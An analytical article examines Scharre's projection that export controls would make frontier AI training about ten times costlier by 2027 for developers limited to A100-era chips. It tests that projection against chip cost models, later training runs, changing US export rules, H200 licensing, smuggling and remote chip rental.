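People disagree widely about how long AI chips last. SpaceDaily quotes critics who put their realistic life at two or three years. *On GPU Depreciation*, by ornncompute, cites figures showing that Microsoft's Azure cloud service retired machines with NVIDIA's K80 and P100 chips seven to nine years after the chips came out, though individual machines may have served for less time. IFP finds that earlier generations were used to train frontier models for about four years. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the end of a chip's life, because a chip that is no longer worth running for a company with Blackwells on order can still be useful to other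 companies.

Software can extend a chip's useful life. The research firm Alpine Macro estimates that software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first (Fortune, 2025). The follower closes the gap this way only if the leader's newer chips gain less from the same software improvements.

Resale prices are a more serious complication for the cost multiple. An analyst quoted by SpaceDaily says AI chips lose 85% to 90% of their market value within three to four years. After four years, with T at 2.1, a used chip at 27% of its original price would match a new one in computing power per dollar. At 10% to 15%, it would be a bargain for a buyer who had cheap power and space and could accept its shorter remaining life. In an open market, the original owner therefore bears much of the loss from obsolescence. Export controls can keep a restricted buyer out of that market, and even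 the A100 is above the American threshold.

Rents include the cost of running the chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) gives December 2025 rents of about $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the same computation costs about 2.1 times as much on the A100. NVIDIA released the A100 in 2020 and announced the H100 in 2022. For a two-year lag, the formula gives a cost ratio of 1.9. One pair of rents isn't enough to establish the rule, but it suggests that cheap used chips don't completely remove the penalty.

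### Why old chips cost more to use

Smaller transistors take up less silicon and use less energy for each operation. In *AI Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built a cost model from these savings. For each manufacturing node, it adds the cost of producing a chip to the cost of the electricity the chip uses.

The model starts from a single imaginary chip and asks what the same circuit would cost on other nodes. According to 3DTested's *TSMC's Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed*, the chip has 90.7 billion transistors and measures 610 square millimetres at 5 nanometres. Manufacturers make chips on discs of silicon called wafers. A wafer on an older node is cheaper, but larger transistors mean that fewer of these chips fit on it. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reproduces the model's prices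 for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips:

| Node | Price per wafer | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | $238 |

The 5-nanometre wafer costs over four times as much as the 16/12-nanometre one, but it yields about 71 of these chips instead of 12.

The model's main result is much larger than these differences. Khan (2020) says in *Why AI Chips Matter* that state-of-the-art chips are at least ten times as cost-effective as similar old ones over a three-year life. "State-of-the-art" here means 16 nanometres or smaller, so the old chips in the comparison use quite old technology. Buteau, in *Compute is not a commodity*, summarises a 2026 paper by Wenqiang Lu that cites a factor of about 33 between leading and trailing nodes, from a model with the same components. The price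 per chip differs by a factor of only 1.4 between 16/12 and 5 nanometres, so electricity costs have to account for most of a tenfold gap. Khan and Mann say that energy costs make older AI chips unaffordable.

Later that year, Jones (2020) argued in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* that the wafer prices were too low at 90 nanometres and too high at 5. The model writes off about 25% of the remaining value of equipment each year, whereas TSMC writes off equal amounts over five years and then nothing. Jones, who sells a competing cost model, conceded that the estimates weren't off by an order of magnitude. Jones's corrections would make old chips look even worse, because they would raise the price at 90 nanometres and lower it at 5. Later reporting supports the price at 5 nanometres, which Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* put at around $16,000.

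A bigger difficulty is that production savings have nearly stopped. In the model, they already disappear between 7 and 5 nanometres. Wafer prices have since risen to a reported $20,000 or more at 3 nanometres and over $30,000 at 2 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that the cost of a transistor fell by about half between 12 and 5 nanometres, but by only 4% from 5 to 3.

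The tenfold figure also compares the wrong nodes for today's question. The A100 is a 7-nanometre chip, and Khan and Mann counted that node as state-of-the-art. In their model, a 7-nanometre chip costs as much to make as a 5-nanometre one, but the 5-nanometre chip uses 30% less power at the same speed. Even if electricity were the whole cost, the 7-nanometre chip would be only 1.4 times as expensive to use.

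Electricity is now a small part of the cost, because buyers pay far more for AI chips than the few hundred dollars in the model. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of constant use would take about $2,600 of electricity, or 8% of the combined cost if the chip itself costs $30,000. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) similarly puts electricity at roughly 10% of the total cost of an A100. According to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025), racks and other equipment cost more than electricity in most data centres.

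Power still matters where a data centre can't get more of it. Each megawatt used by old chips is unavailable for better ones, however cheap the electricity is. Princeton CITP makes this argument about H100s, citing an index in which Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times as efficient. That figure can't refer to ordinary training arithmetic, because the B300's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is only 2.25 times the H100's and NVIDIA's top chips have been drawing more power.

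*Defying Moore* also gives a newer estimate of how much the manufacturing node contributes to speed. It divides a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory speed and by delays. Moving the same design from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast but doesn't speed up memory. If 26% of the running time depends on memory speed, the whole program can't run even four times as fast, and the estimate for language models is 2.9 times at best. For a move from 7 to 3 nanometres, the estimate is 1.45 times. A 3-nanometre wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a 12-nanometre one, so a 2.9-fold speedup from a chip of the same size barely improves speed per dollar of silicon.

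Only the direction of Khan and Mann's result and their warning about very old nodes still hold. Most of the recent growth in price-performance came from chip design and shorter number formats, which their model holds fixed. Its factor of ten therefore can't independently support Scharre's, even though the numbers match.

### How long can extra spending make up the difference?

A follower can match the leader's compute by multiplying its spending by the cost multiple. If the leader's spending stays level, raising the follower's budget by a factor k offsets

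T × log2(k)

years of frozen hardware. With T at 2.1, doubling the budget buys 2.1 years, and a tenfold increase buys seven. When the leader's chips double every two years and the follower's every three, one doubling of the budget lasts six years. A follower with a constant lag of three years has to spend 2.7 times as much as the leader, but that factor never grows.

The leader's spending has grown too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. A follower whose hardware stopped improving would have to match that performance growth entirely by spending more. Over four years, its spending would rise 39-fold, while the leader's would rise 13-fold. Without more efficient chips, the follower's power needs would also rise 39-fold, compared with 16-fold for the leaders, whose needs doubled each year.

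A follower can match one training run far more easily than a whole industry. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are committing over $700 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute*. If half of that went on chips, a follower that pays 3.7 times as much for the same computing power would need about $1.3 trillion to match it. A single run uses only a small part of that computing power, so the follower can concentrate its chips on one model, leaving fewer for experiments and for serving users.

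The follower can also train for longer. This takes the same number of chip-hours, so it doesn't lower the cost multiple, but the follower needs fewer chips at once. The nine-month economic limit on training runs matters less to a follower with frozen hardware, because it has no better chips to wait for, although it would still miss improvements in algorithms during a longer run.

All this assumes that money can buy more chips. CNAS (2026), the think tank that published Scharre's study, reports a chip shortage in which even American AI companies "can't get enough of them". If the supply of old chips available to a restricted buyer is fixed, higher bids raise the price without adding computing power. Scharre calls it a "naive assumption" that a hardware-restricted actor can simply pay for more old chips and longer runs, and warns that connecting so many chips is a serious engineering problem.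 A larger cluster of slower chips has more links and more parts that can fail. If these problems cut utilisation from 40% to 30%, the cost multiple would rise by another third.

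## Where does the projection of a tenfold cost by 2027 come from?

Scharre gets the factor of ten by putting seven years into the frozen-hardware formula. He calculates what a frontier model would cost in each later year for a developer who can get nothing better than 2020 chips, compared with a rival on the newest chips. Price-performance was doubling every 2.1 years, which an appendix to the study converts into a tenfold improvement in 6.98 years, and seven years from 2020 is 2027. The multiple depends only on the doubling time and the number of years, but the dollar amounts that go with it need more inputs, which are less certain.

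### The inputs

The cost projection starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022. Scharre relied on Epoch AI's estimates that the final training run cost $50 million (90% interval $30 million to $90 million) and used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP (1.1 to 3.9 × 10^25). All later amounts are in 2022 dollars. GPT-4 used about ten times as much compute as the trend for large models at the time, so the projection describes the most expensive model of each year, and a typical large model would cost much less.

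Three growth rates carry the projection forward:

- Training compute for the largest models doubles every 7.0 months (95% interval 5.7 to 8.6).
- Price-performance doubles every 2.1 years (1.6 to 2.91). Scharre calls this a 95% interval, though Epoch AI published the same range as a 90% one.
- The cost of the largest training run doubles every 9.7 months (7.3 to 13.5).

Epoch AI measured the growth in compute and price-performance. Scharre had to work out the growth in cost, because developers rarely publish what a run costs. He attributed to spending the growth in compute that better chips don't explain. Compute doubles every 7.0 months, which is 12 ÷ 7.0, or 1.71, doublings a year. Price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, so better chips account for 1 ÷ 2.1, or 0.48, doublings a year. The remaining 1.24 come from spending, which therefore doubles every 9.7 months. Each year, compute grows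 3.3-fold, price-performance 1.4-fold and cost 2.4-fold.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* directly estimates that the cost of training large models grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, which gives the same result. Epoch AI's other estimates, 2.8 and 3.5, are higher.

### From the inputs to a factor of ten

With hardware frozen in 2020, the formula becomes:

cost multiple = 2^((year − 2020) ÷ 2.1)

Scharre doesn't state this formula, but it reproduces the multiples and dollar figures in the study. The second column of the table comes from the formula. An asterisk marks a dollar figure that follows from Scharre's inputs but doesn't appear in the study.

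| Year | Multiple from the formula | Multiple in the study | Frontier run on the newest chips | Same run on 2020 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.9 | 2 | $50 million | $100 million |
| 2024 | 3.7 | nearly 4 | $280 million | about $1 billion |
| 2025 | 5.2 | 5 | $650 million | over $3 billion |
| 2026 | 7.2 | none given | $1.5 billion | over $10 billion |
| 2027 | 10.1 | about 10 | $3.6 billion | $36 billion* |
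| 2028 | 14.0 | none given | $9 billion | $120 billion |

Both developers need the same compute for the same run, so errors in the estimates of GPT-4's cost or the growth of training compute can't change the factor of ten. But they greatly affect whether anyone could afford the run. Across the interval for cost growth alone, the frontier run of 2027 could cost anywhere from $1.1 billion to $15 billion.

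The restricted developer's costs double every 7.0 months, as fast as training compute, while the leader's double every 9.7. Scharre put the most that a private company could spend on training at roughly $20 billion. On the study's inputs, the leader's costs reach that limit in 2029, and by the same arithmetic the restricted developer's costs reach it in the middle of 2026. Scharre concluded that export controls, if they worked, would soon price restricted developers out of the frontier. (The study also expects better algorithms to bring them any given capability two to three years late, which is a separate claim.)

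Whether a tenfold cost prices anyone out also depends on how much the leader spends, and Scharre thought the leader's spending might well slow down. In a slower version of the cost projection, the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months every year, and the frontier run of 2027 costs $1.2 billion instead of $3.6 billion. The study doesn't apply the hardware penalty to this version, but a tenfold penalty would raise the cost to $12 billion, an enormous sum for one model but below the $20 billion limit. So even if the tenfold projection is exactly right, a rich enough company or a government could still choose to pay.

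### What the projection takes for granted

Scharre is open about most of the simplifications. Five of them affect the multiple directly:

- The controls work perfectly. This makes the multiple too high if buyers find ways around them. Scharre mentions smuggling, companies that restructure to escape the rules, and rented computing power in the cloud, which the controls didn't cover at the time.
- The threshold never moves. A looser threshold would lower the multiple and a tighter one could raise it. The rules had already tightened once by the time Scharre wrote. NVIDIA had responded to the first controls with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department banned those too.
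- The best chip available is the A100, which NVIDIA released in 2020. This also pushes the multiple up, because Chinese companies had bought about 100,000 A800s and H800s before the ban, and the H800 belongs to the generation of 2022.
- Chinese chips don't improve. Any progress would lower the multiple. Scharre points to a Huawei phone from 2023 whose processor came from a 7-nanometre line at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, but doubted that SMIC could make such chips in large numbers with the equipment it had.
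- A larger number of old chips can do the work of new ones with no engineering loss. This makes the multiple too low.

The first four mostly make the projection too high, which is why Scharre calls it an "upper bound" on cost. But he warns in the same paragraph that it "likely underestimates the engineering challenges", and a number that leaves out a real cost can't be an upper bound on the total. A more sensible reading is that losing access to better chips would multiply the cost by at most about ten by 2027, if the old chips worked together as well as new ones do. Even that holds only for a doubling time of 2.1 years, because faster progress in chips would raise the multiple.

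Training the study's projected frontier model of 2027 would be a large engineering problem. It would take 8.0 × 10^27 FLOP, which at 40% utilisation would require about 7.4 million A100s for 100 days, or 2.7 million for nine months. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 A100s for GPT-4. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, or about 4.8 million A100s. The leader would also need a huge cluster, but it would have far fewer chips to connect and keep running.

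Nobody has measured how much utilisation such a cluster would lose. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% for Chinese developers' H800s, below their usual assumption, because of the chip's slower connections. That range is a judgement by two Epoch AI researchers about a modified H100, so it is weak evidence for how millions of A100s would perform. If the restricted developer got 30% utilisation and the leader got 40%, the projected cost multiple for 2027 would be 13.

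The projection also holds old chips at their original price. Cheap second-hand chips would lower the multiple, and a shortage of old chips would raise it. It's hard to predict which effect would be larger.

### How much the answer moves

The doubling time is part of an exponent, so a modest error in it changes the result a lot. The table gives the multiple for 2027 under other reasonable inputs. Every row except the first is a recalculation with Scharre's formula.

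| Last year of free access to new chips | Doubling time of price-performance | Multiple in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.1 years (Scharre) | 10 |
| 2020 | 1.6 years (fast end of the interval) | 21 |
| 2020 | 2.91 years (slow end) | 5.3 |
| 2020 | 1.7 years | 17 |
| 2020 | 2.1 years until 2023, then 1.7 | 14 |
| 2020 | 2.0 years | 11 |
| 2022 | 2.1 years | 5.2 |
| 2022 | 1.7 years | 7.7 |

The multiple reaches ten in 2025 at the fast end of the interval and in 2029 at the slow end. The 17 comes from Epoch AI's current doubling time, but that trend only covers chips sold since 2023, so using it for earlier years is questionable. Applying it only from 2023 gives 14. The two-year doubling that fits 8-bit and 16-bit training gives 11. The newer doubling times suggest that ten is, if anything, slightly low.

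The base year is more troublesome, partly because the study gives two. In the text, the restricted developer gets no improvements after 2020, because that is when the A100 was released. The captions of the two graphs of this developer's costs give 2022 instead. The dollar figures fit only 2020, so the captions are probably a mistake. With a base year of 2022, a model on GPT-4's level would have cost the restricted developer $50 million in 2022, the same as everyone else, but the study puts it at $100 million. The frontier model of 2028 would cost about $62 billion instead of $120 billion.

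Still, 2022 may be the better choice for some purposes. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on A100s, so a developer who had only A100s in 2022 was at no disadvantage to OpenAI. The projection nevertheless doubles that developer's costs, to $100 million for a run that cost $50 million on the same chips, because the formula starts counting when a chip comes out, even though leading developers go on using it for years.

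The same thing happened with the next generation. According to Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 4, its flagship model of 2025, with 246 million hours of computing on H100s, which NVIDIA had announced in 2022. Epoch AI estimated the cost once from rental prices and once from the purchase price and power, and got $490 million both times. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so xAI got roughly 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, compared with OpenAI's 4.2 × 10^17 for GPT-4. A developer who still paid GPT-4's price for computation in 2025 would have paid about $1.2 billion for Grok 4, or 2.4 times as much as xAI. Scharre's formula gives a ratio of 5.2 for that year. With 2022 as the base year, it gives 2.7, which is much closer to 2.4.

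This compares two training runs using rough estimates for both (GPT-4's cost and compute are each uncertain by nearly a factor of two), so the close match is only weak evidence. But the direction makes sense. The projected tenfold cost gap is between a developer stuck with A100s and one who trains on the newest chips as soon as they go on sale. A gap of around fivefold with leading developers looks more likely in 2027, provided they stay as far behind the newest chips as they were in 2022 and 2025.

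### The projected costs against later training runs

Scharre's dollar figures for the leader can now be checked against some evidence. Scharre presents them as extrapolations of existing trends, not predictions, but checking them is still a useful test of the study's inputs. An asterisk again marks numbers calculated from published inputs.

| Year | Projected cost | Projected compute (FLOP) | Largest known run | Estimated cost | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
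|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $280 million | 2.3 × 10^26 | GPT-4.5 | $390–480 million* | about 3 × 10^26* |
| 2025 | $650 million | 7.4 × 10^26* | Grok 4 | $490 million | 5 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $1.5 billion | 2.4 × 10^27* | none larger than Grok 4 by mid-2026 | – | – |

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but probably trained it between May and September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of $390 million to $480 million, depending on how one averages, and about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The extremes give costs of $130 million and $1.2 billion, so Scharre's $280 million is well within the range.

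Epoch AI's list of large models gives a far lower estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which Epoch inferred from the model's scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch says it has better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and training time than about its compute, so the higher figure deserves more weight.

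Judging by release dates, the projection was about a year early. Scharre expected a model to pass 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, at a cost of about $155 million. The first model that Epoch AI estimates passed that level is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. The largest 2024 model for which Epoch AI has an estimate used about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

For 2025, the projected cost was about a third higher than the estimate for Grok 4, or slightly more after adjusting for inflation since 2022, and the projected compute was about 50% higher. These errors are small for a three-year extrapolation of something that more than doubles every year. Scharre's compute trend also came closer to Grok 4 than Epoch AI's fivefold trend, which would have reached five times Grok 4's compute by 2025 if extended from GPT-4.

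The projection appears least accurate for 2026. Grok 4 was still the largest training run in Epoch AI's records that summer, and it used about a fifth of the compute projected for the year. The study implies a 31-fold rise in cost since GPT-4, while Poleg's chart shows a tenfold rise. Runs missing from the records may explain part of both gaps.

Developers have also been spending a larger share of their money on things other than the final training run. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of that spending pays for experiments, artificial training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu estimate that only about 10% of the $5 billion went into final runs for released models. They found shares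 of 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers.

Scharre's dollar amounts cover only final runs, so they leave out most of the cost of developing a frontier model. A restricted developer's hardware costs are higher for experiments too. At the study's multiple for 2024, matching OpenAI's final runs of that year would have cost about $1.9 billion, and matching all its research computing about $19 billion. A company behind the frontier may not need to match all of it, though. Denain and Wu point out that such a company can skip many of the experiments by learning from published work, studying its rivals' models or training on their output. MiniMax's higher share for final runs would fit that explanation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to tell how much a follower saves.

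## Which American chips could Chinese developers get?

The best chip that NVIDIA could legally sell in China was much better than the A100 of 2020 for about a year, then much worse, and since January 2026 has been better again, at least on paper. Chinese companies have also used newer American chips by smuggling them in or by renting them in other countries, which was legal until November 2026. Scharre's projection assumes that a Chinese developer can never get anything better than the A100.

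### Four years of changing rules

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA cut the connection speed of its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800, which had the same peak speed on AI arithmetic as the originals. For several months in 2023, Chinese developers could therefore buy a chip that calculated as fast as the best one on sale in the United States, though large groups of these chips worked together less well.

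In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Even a chip with a TPP of 1,600 now needs a licence if it is dense enough, so NVIDIA couldn't avoid the rule by selling smaller chips with TPPs just under 4,800. NVIDIA responded with the H20, a slowed-down relative of the H100. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density and less than half the A100's.

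The new limits did not cover memory, so NVIDIA gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, with 96 gigabytes delivering 4 trillion bytes per second. The H20 can do only 37 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte, compared with just under 300 for the H100. That makes it a poor chip for training but a good one for running finished models, during which a chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $18 billion on H20s between January 2024 and September 2025. Together, those chips had roughly the processing performance of 225,000 H100s.

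In December 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) itself. The rule covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. This limit generally allows the old HBM2 standard and restricts everything newer. The rule doesn't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so the H20 stayed on sale. It mainly affects Chinese companies that need memory for their own chips.

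In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Buyers in China already needed licences, so the rule would have changed little for them. It would have changed a good deal for countries where Chinese companies rent chips or through which smugglers ship them. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't.

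In April 2025 the US government also restricted the H20, telling NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August NVIDIA agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Epoch AI estimates that H20 sales fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.9 billion in the second and $0.2 billion in the third.

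Then, in December 2025, the United States agreed to let approved customers in China buy the H200, in return for a 25% fee on the sales. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It scores about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. That threshold is still in the rules, but the Bureau has considered applications to sell the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X, case by case since January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Before that, they faced an effective presumption of denial. The seller must show that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screens its own users, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the chips.

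The fixed threshold lasted about three years, loosely speaking. Washington closed the gap that had allowed H800 exports, and later began to license chips of the same speed.

### Were the H200s delivered?

American officials approved the sale of 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies had applied to sell 3.4 million. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each got permission to buy 75,000 NVIDIA chips, and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales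 faster.

If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have about four times the total processing performance of all the H20s sold. At 40% utilisation, the 75,000 NVIDIA chips approved for a single company could do about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, half as much as it took to train Grok 4.

Very few of these chips seem to have arrived. The committee's records, dated 11 May, list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) specifies that his statement also covered Hong Kong. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks, according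 to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Ten thousand H200s are enough for a training run about the size of the one for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

Chinese regulators were the main obstacle. The same report says they wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland, to protect the market for Chinese ones, and said companies could ship them to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that Hong Kong doesn't have the power to run them.

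NVIDIA forecast no data-centre revenue from China even as it shipped the first H200s there in August, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Its November forecast again assumed no revenue from AI chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). EconoTimes also repeats a report that NVIDIA had stopped shipping H200s to China altogether, which is third-hand but consistent with the forecasts.

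Scharre's model doesn't account for a government that turns down better chips. A developer in China who can't get H200s faces the same penalty whichever government is responsible, but Beijing could lift its part of the restriction within weeks. The approvals suggest that hundreds of thousands of H200s might follow, if NVIDIA had them to sell and Washington still allowed the sales.

### How far behind are the exportable chips?

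Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the best exportable chips with NVIDIA's B300, the fastest in their data. Epoch AI's price table allows a similar comparison with the GB300 version of that chip. Each number below is the newer chip's performance divided by the older chip's. An asterisk marks a number calculated from the published figures.

| Older chip | TPP per chip, Del Sozzo and colleagues | TPP per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues | TPP per dollar, Epoch AI* | The same, with the GB300 at 8 bits* |
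|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 23.6 | 5.16 | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| A100 | 11* | – | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| H200 | 3.54 | 2.57 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The figure of 23.6 is the most dramatic but the least useful for working out costs, because it compares the chips one for one. An H20 is much cheaper than a B300, so a buyer can get several for the price of one B300. The per-chip gap does show how many more chips a developer would have to connect and keep running. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 B300s, as measured by TPP, would take 236,000 H20s.

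The two sets of per-dollar figures differ mostly because they use different prices. Del Sozzo and colleagues' ratios imply that a B300 costs about 4.6 times as much as an H20, while Epoch AI's imply that a GB300 costs about 3.5 times as much. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to approximate the B300's price from that of a complete server, and Epoch AI warns that its prices are especially uncertain for chips sold into restricted markets. The two sources nearly agree on the H200, although Epoch AI uses the H100's speed and price for it.

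All of the TPP ratios flatter the newest chips. Where a chip can work with several number formats, the American rules count the one that gives the highest score. The H20 and H200 reach their highest score with 8-bit numbers, but the B300 gets its 56,000 with 4-bit numbers and scores only 36,000 at 8 bits. A developer who trains with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers gains nothing from the difference. At 8 bits, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200 instead of 3.54 times, and only about 1.7 times as good per dollar on Del Sozzo and colleagues' prices. The last column of the table makes the same correction to Epoch AI's figures. (It assumes that the GB300 loses the same share of its score as the B300.)

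These ratios allow a rough check on Scharre's frozen-hardware formula, because the A100 came out in 2020 and the GB300 in 2025. For that interval the formula gives a cost multiple of 5.2. Epoch AI's prices give 3.6, or 2.3 at 8 bits, so a developer stuck with A100s had a smaller cost disadvantage in 2025 than the formula implies, at least against a rival who bought from NVIDIA. A ratio of 3.6 over five years means a doubling time of 2.7 years, slower than the trends suggest. The check uses only one pair of chips, and the A100 price is from 2023, the last year in which Epoch AI records A100 sales. But a smaller gap than the formula gives is plausible, since NVIDIA could charge far more for its best chips in 2025 than before the AI boom.

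At the price Google pays its manufacturing partners, its TPU v6e offers about nine times as much processing performance per dollar as an A100, even without using 4-bit numbers. No single multiple describes the American lead, because a Chinese developer with A100s would have been nearly four times as far behind Google in 2025 as behind an American company that bought GB300s and trained at 8 bits.

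For most of the time since late 2023, though, Chinese developers couldn't legally buy A100s either. The best chip they could legally buy was the H20, which offers half the A100's processing performance per dollar. Scharre therefore overestimated what Chinese developers could legally buy. In his model, the restricted developer can keep buying 2020 chips at 2020 performance per dollar, but under the actual rules legal buyers got much less.

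If the H200 reaches China, it reverses this. The American fee may raise its price. If NVIDIA charged enough to keep its usual revenue after paying the 25% fee, the chip would cost a third more, and the gap in Epoch AI's figures would grow from 2.3 to 3.1. The newest American chips are already better than the ones in the table. NVIDIA reported in November 2026 that it had shipped systems based on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If price-performance keeps doubling every two years and the H200 remains the best chip China can buy, the H200's disadvantage will grow by about 40% a year.

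### Smuggled chips

A restricted buyer who gets around the rules can obtain better chips than any it could buy legally. It is very uncertain how many have done so, because the only people who know have good reason to hide it. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

If the smuggled chips were mostly H100s, the middle estimate would equal about the processing performance of all the H20s sold in 2024. A developer with all the smuggled chips in a single data centre could have trained a model of Grok 4's size in about 100 days. Smuggling would be a minor matter at the low end of the range, but China's main source of American computing power that year at the high end. "Perfectly enforced" could therefore have been a fair approximation or badly wrong, depending on the true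 number.

In either case, 140,000 chips are less useful for training when they are spread over many buyers. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them, and smugglers tend to deliver in small lots. Smuggled chips are better suited to smaller runs, experiments and serving users.

Buyers turn to smuggled chips because they can be better value than legal ones, even at a large markup. On Epoch AI's figures, a buyer whose legal choice is the H20 could pay up to seven times the normal price for a smuggled GB300 and still get more processing performance per dollar. If the legal choice is the H200, the smuggled chip is better value only up to 2.3 times its normal price, or 1.5 times if only 8-bit speed matters. Legal H200 sales would therefore greatly reduce smugglers' margins, if Beijing let the chips in.

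American authorities clearly think smuggling continues. In November 2026 the Bureau began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed NVIDIA the same month, in an investigation into whether its advanced chips had reached China.

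### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could more easily use the same chips in data centres abroad. A developer in Beijing can send a training job to a data centre in Malaysia and download the finished model without any chip entering China. This was legal for years. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the position to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export rules don't cover the supply of computing power over a network. The Bureau confirmed this in 2014.

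Press reports in 2025 described Alibaba and ByteDance training models in South-East Asian data centres full of NVIDIA chips. Renting chips abroad like this is probably the most important exception to Scharre's assumptions. Renters get current chips in large connected clusters at close to the market price, so their cost multiple is close to one, but they can only use as much capacity as they can find. Nobody outside the industry has a good total for the chips rented this way, since cloud companies seldom disclose their customers.

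The American government has now moved to close this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips.

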